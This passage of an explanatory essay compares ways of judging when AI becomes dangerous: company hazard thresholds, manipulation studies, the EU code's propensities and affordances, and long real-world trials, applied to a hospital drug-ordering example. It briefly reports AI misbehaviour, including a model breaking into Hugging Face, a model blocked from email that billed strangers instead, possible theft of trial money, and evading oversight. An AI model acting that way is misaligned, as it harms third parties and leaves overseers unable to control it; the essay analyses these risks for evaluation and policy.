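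The companies track only the dangers they have listed, and OpenAI lists a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, newly made possible by AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Requiring that a danger be measurable is practical, since nobody can enforce a threshold without a test, but it means that dangers nobody knows how to test for have no threshold.

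OpenAI removed manipulation from its list of risks in April 2025. Its earlier framework had a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. OpenAI now says persuasion doesn't meet its criteria for the list, without specifying which ones it fails, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Instead of tracking persuasion as a risk, according to Fortune (2025), it bans the use of its models for political campaigns and lobbying and monitors how people use them after release.

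Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced by OpenAI's reasons for removing persuasion from the framework. He agreed that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but didn't think that excused the company. He asked OpenAI's model o3, which recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject for research. OpenAI still studies some persuasion under "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, which includes deceiving people where the attack requires it.

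Google DeepMind kept a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over its interactions with people, enough to cause additional severe harm. The wording could cover trust-building, because the interactions could last months. The company calls the threshold exploratory and recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, reasoning that this harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

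Google DeepMind (2026) tests for manipulation with human volunteers. Researchers record each person's attitude, then randomly assign them to a group without AI or to one of two groups with AI. The model is explicitly instructed to steer people in only one of the AI groups. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again and observe how people behave. They assess how readily the model tries to manipulate people as well as whether it succeeds, which is an improvement on most persuasion studies. But measuring people before and after a session provides little evidence of how a model might influence a colleague who has worked with it for a year and no longer checks what it does.

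OpenAI is now rewriting its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dates back to 2023. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why a list of abilities was inadequate. The unreleased model involved had no Critical designation, which OpenAI first gave to a different model, Astra. Internet access and hundreds of copies working together helped the unreleased model break in. OpenAI says the new framework will better reflect "the environments in which" its models operate.

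A more recent proposal returns to a general measure. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) proposes that AI companies agree on a series of limits and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. OpenAI suggests judging whether a model has reached a limit partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Companies can easily measure perplexity during training, and it would be harder to dispute than a survey of staff. Perplexity probably falls as dangerous skills improve but, like the automation rate, it doesn't show where the danger starts. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be.

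### Counting circumstances as well as abilities

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists three sources of risk in a model: capabilities, propensities and affordances. The propensities include making things up and resisting attempts to change the model's goals. The affordances include access to tools and physical systems, the amount of human oversight and the number of users.

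A calculation with invented figures shows why these belong on the list. Suppose the hospital's model places 400 orders a day, one in a thousand is dangerously wrong, and managers who barely read them catch 10% of the errors. About 131 dangerous orders get through in a year. A model that made a tenth as many mistakes would cut this to 13. If the managers kept the old model but read carefully enough to catch 95% of its errors, only about seven would get through. In this case better oversight stops more dangerous orders than a much better model would, and a test of the model would not detect the difference.

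Google DeepMind also considers propensities and affordances when it identifies possible risks, but it sets its thresholds by capability. If a model reaches no threshold, the company deems the risk acceptable, whatever the model's propensities and affordances. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the latest version overall but criticizes its continued reliance on the company's internal judgment, with little external accountability.

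A list of circumstances is harder to apply than a capability threshold. The EU code does not specify how many logins are too many. Developers also do most of the assessing, and they may not know that managers in one hospital group have stopped reading drug orders. The hospital knows, or could find out, but it didn't build the model and the code doesn't apply to it. The safety chapter also covers only the most capable general-purpose models, so it may not apply to an older or smaller model with the same logins.

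### Long trials in real settings

An evaluator can put an AI into a real setting and watch what it does, instead of listing circumstances. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues have argued for long, open-ended trials of this kind, mainly because the tasks easiest to turn into a benchmark tend to be the least like professional work, which is messy and depends on context. A long trial also lets evaluators read the logs to find out why something went wrong, whereas a benchmark usually produces only a score.

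An early proposal from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was to give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could make $1 million. Interconnects prefers this to the other popular tests of AGI because the goal is clear and ambitious. One of its readers objected that a model might succeed through a trick, such as very fast trading, that is trivial for a machine and would be little evidence of general ability. The AI could also steal the money, and an evaluator who checked only the bank balance would count that as a success.

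Real trials have already revealed behaviors that no benchmark tested for, because nobody had expected them. At Andon Market, Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, a model blocked from sending email began billing strangers instead.

Long trials are poor at detecting rare disasters. If an evaluator runs ten month-long trials and no disaster occurs, the chance of disaster in each month could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Running hundreds of trials would be slow enough that the developer might replace the model before they finished. Results are also hard to compare, since one shop may have better customers than another. And a trial realistic enough to be informative may harm people who never agreed to take part.

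The results of a trial also apply mainly to the place where it happened. A month-long trial in a gift shop would not show what the same model might do with logins for forty hospitals. An evaluator would have to test the model in the hospitals to learn that.

### Which of them would flag the hospital's model

| Approach | What it detects | What it misses | How to measure it | Would it flag the hospital's model? |
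|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-worker definition | Broad job skills | Access, reliance, propensity | Samples of paid work | No |
| Tests that need a body | General physical skill | Harm through hired people or drones | Robots in unfamiliar places | No |
| Mental faculties | Strengths and gaps in basic abilities | Expert skills and circumstances | Adapted human tests | No |
| Carlsmith's definition | Planners with expert skill at something powerful | Weaker systems with wide access | Skill tests; none agreed for strategic awareness | No |
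| Self-sufficiency | AI that no longer needs people | A takeover while people still do physical work | Count the people AI needs | No |
| Hazard thresholds | Skill at specific kinds of harm | Unlisted dangers; access | Expert tests and trials | No, unless it is also stealthy |
| EU code | Access, oversight and tendencies, as well as skill | Deployments the developer can't see | Model tests and details of use | Yes, if the code covers it and the developer knows |
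| Long real trials | Unexpected conduct in one setting | Rare failures; other settings | Weeks of observation | Yes, if held there |

Google DeepMind's tracked level is the exception for stealth. A model of modest skill might reach it, but the level depends on evading oversight, and the hospital's model doesn't need to evade managers who aren't monitoring it. Anthropic's revised threshold for access and reliance is the closest of the company thresholds to covering the hospital's case, though it also requires some skill at subterfuge.

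The two approaches that could flag the model are also the hardest to reduce to a number. Both require information about a particular workplace, and a developer could not assess the workplace of every customer of a popular model. The developer could at least find out which customers had allowed the model to spend money or change permissions, and assess those first.

The same pattern would be much more dangerous in a power grid or an AI company than in a single hospital group, and closer to the catastrophes that Carlsmith and Cotra have in mind. The answers in the table would be nearly the same.

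### Why forecasters should keep the remote-worker definition

The remote-worker definition is still useful for forecasting the economy, even if it is less suited to spotting a dangerous deployment. Cotra argues that different purposes call for different milestones. Predicting unemployment, tax revenue or electricity demand requires knowing how much paid work AI can do, but whether AI can make its own chips without humans hardly matters for those forecasts.

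A forecast is also more useful if people keep asking the same question. Sarma and colleagues describe a large survey of AI researchers that gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years sooner than the survey a year before. For the similar-sounding full automation of labour, the newer survey gave 2116. Changing a question's framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Given such large differences, the change in answers to one fixed question is probably more informative than the dates themselves, and a forecaster who switched to a better definition every year would lose that information.

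The hazard thresholds also still include job-based measures. OpenAI compares a model to a mid-career engineer, and Google DeepMind asks whether AI could replace a research team. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise their plans if AI can independently finish software projects lasting several weeks, or if it automates more than half of AI research. All of this is remote work, and it is closely connected to the danger because AI research is how AI gets more capable.

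An AI's skill at remote work may give some warning of cases like the hospital. If organisations stop checking an AI's decisions as its error rate falls, a forecast of its job skills is also a rough forecast of how much they will rely on it. A health regulator could use that forecast to decide when to start inspecting how hospitals approve drug orders, though inspectors would still have to visit the hospitals to find out who was reading the orders.
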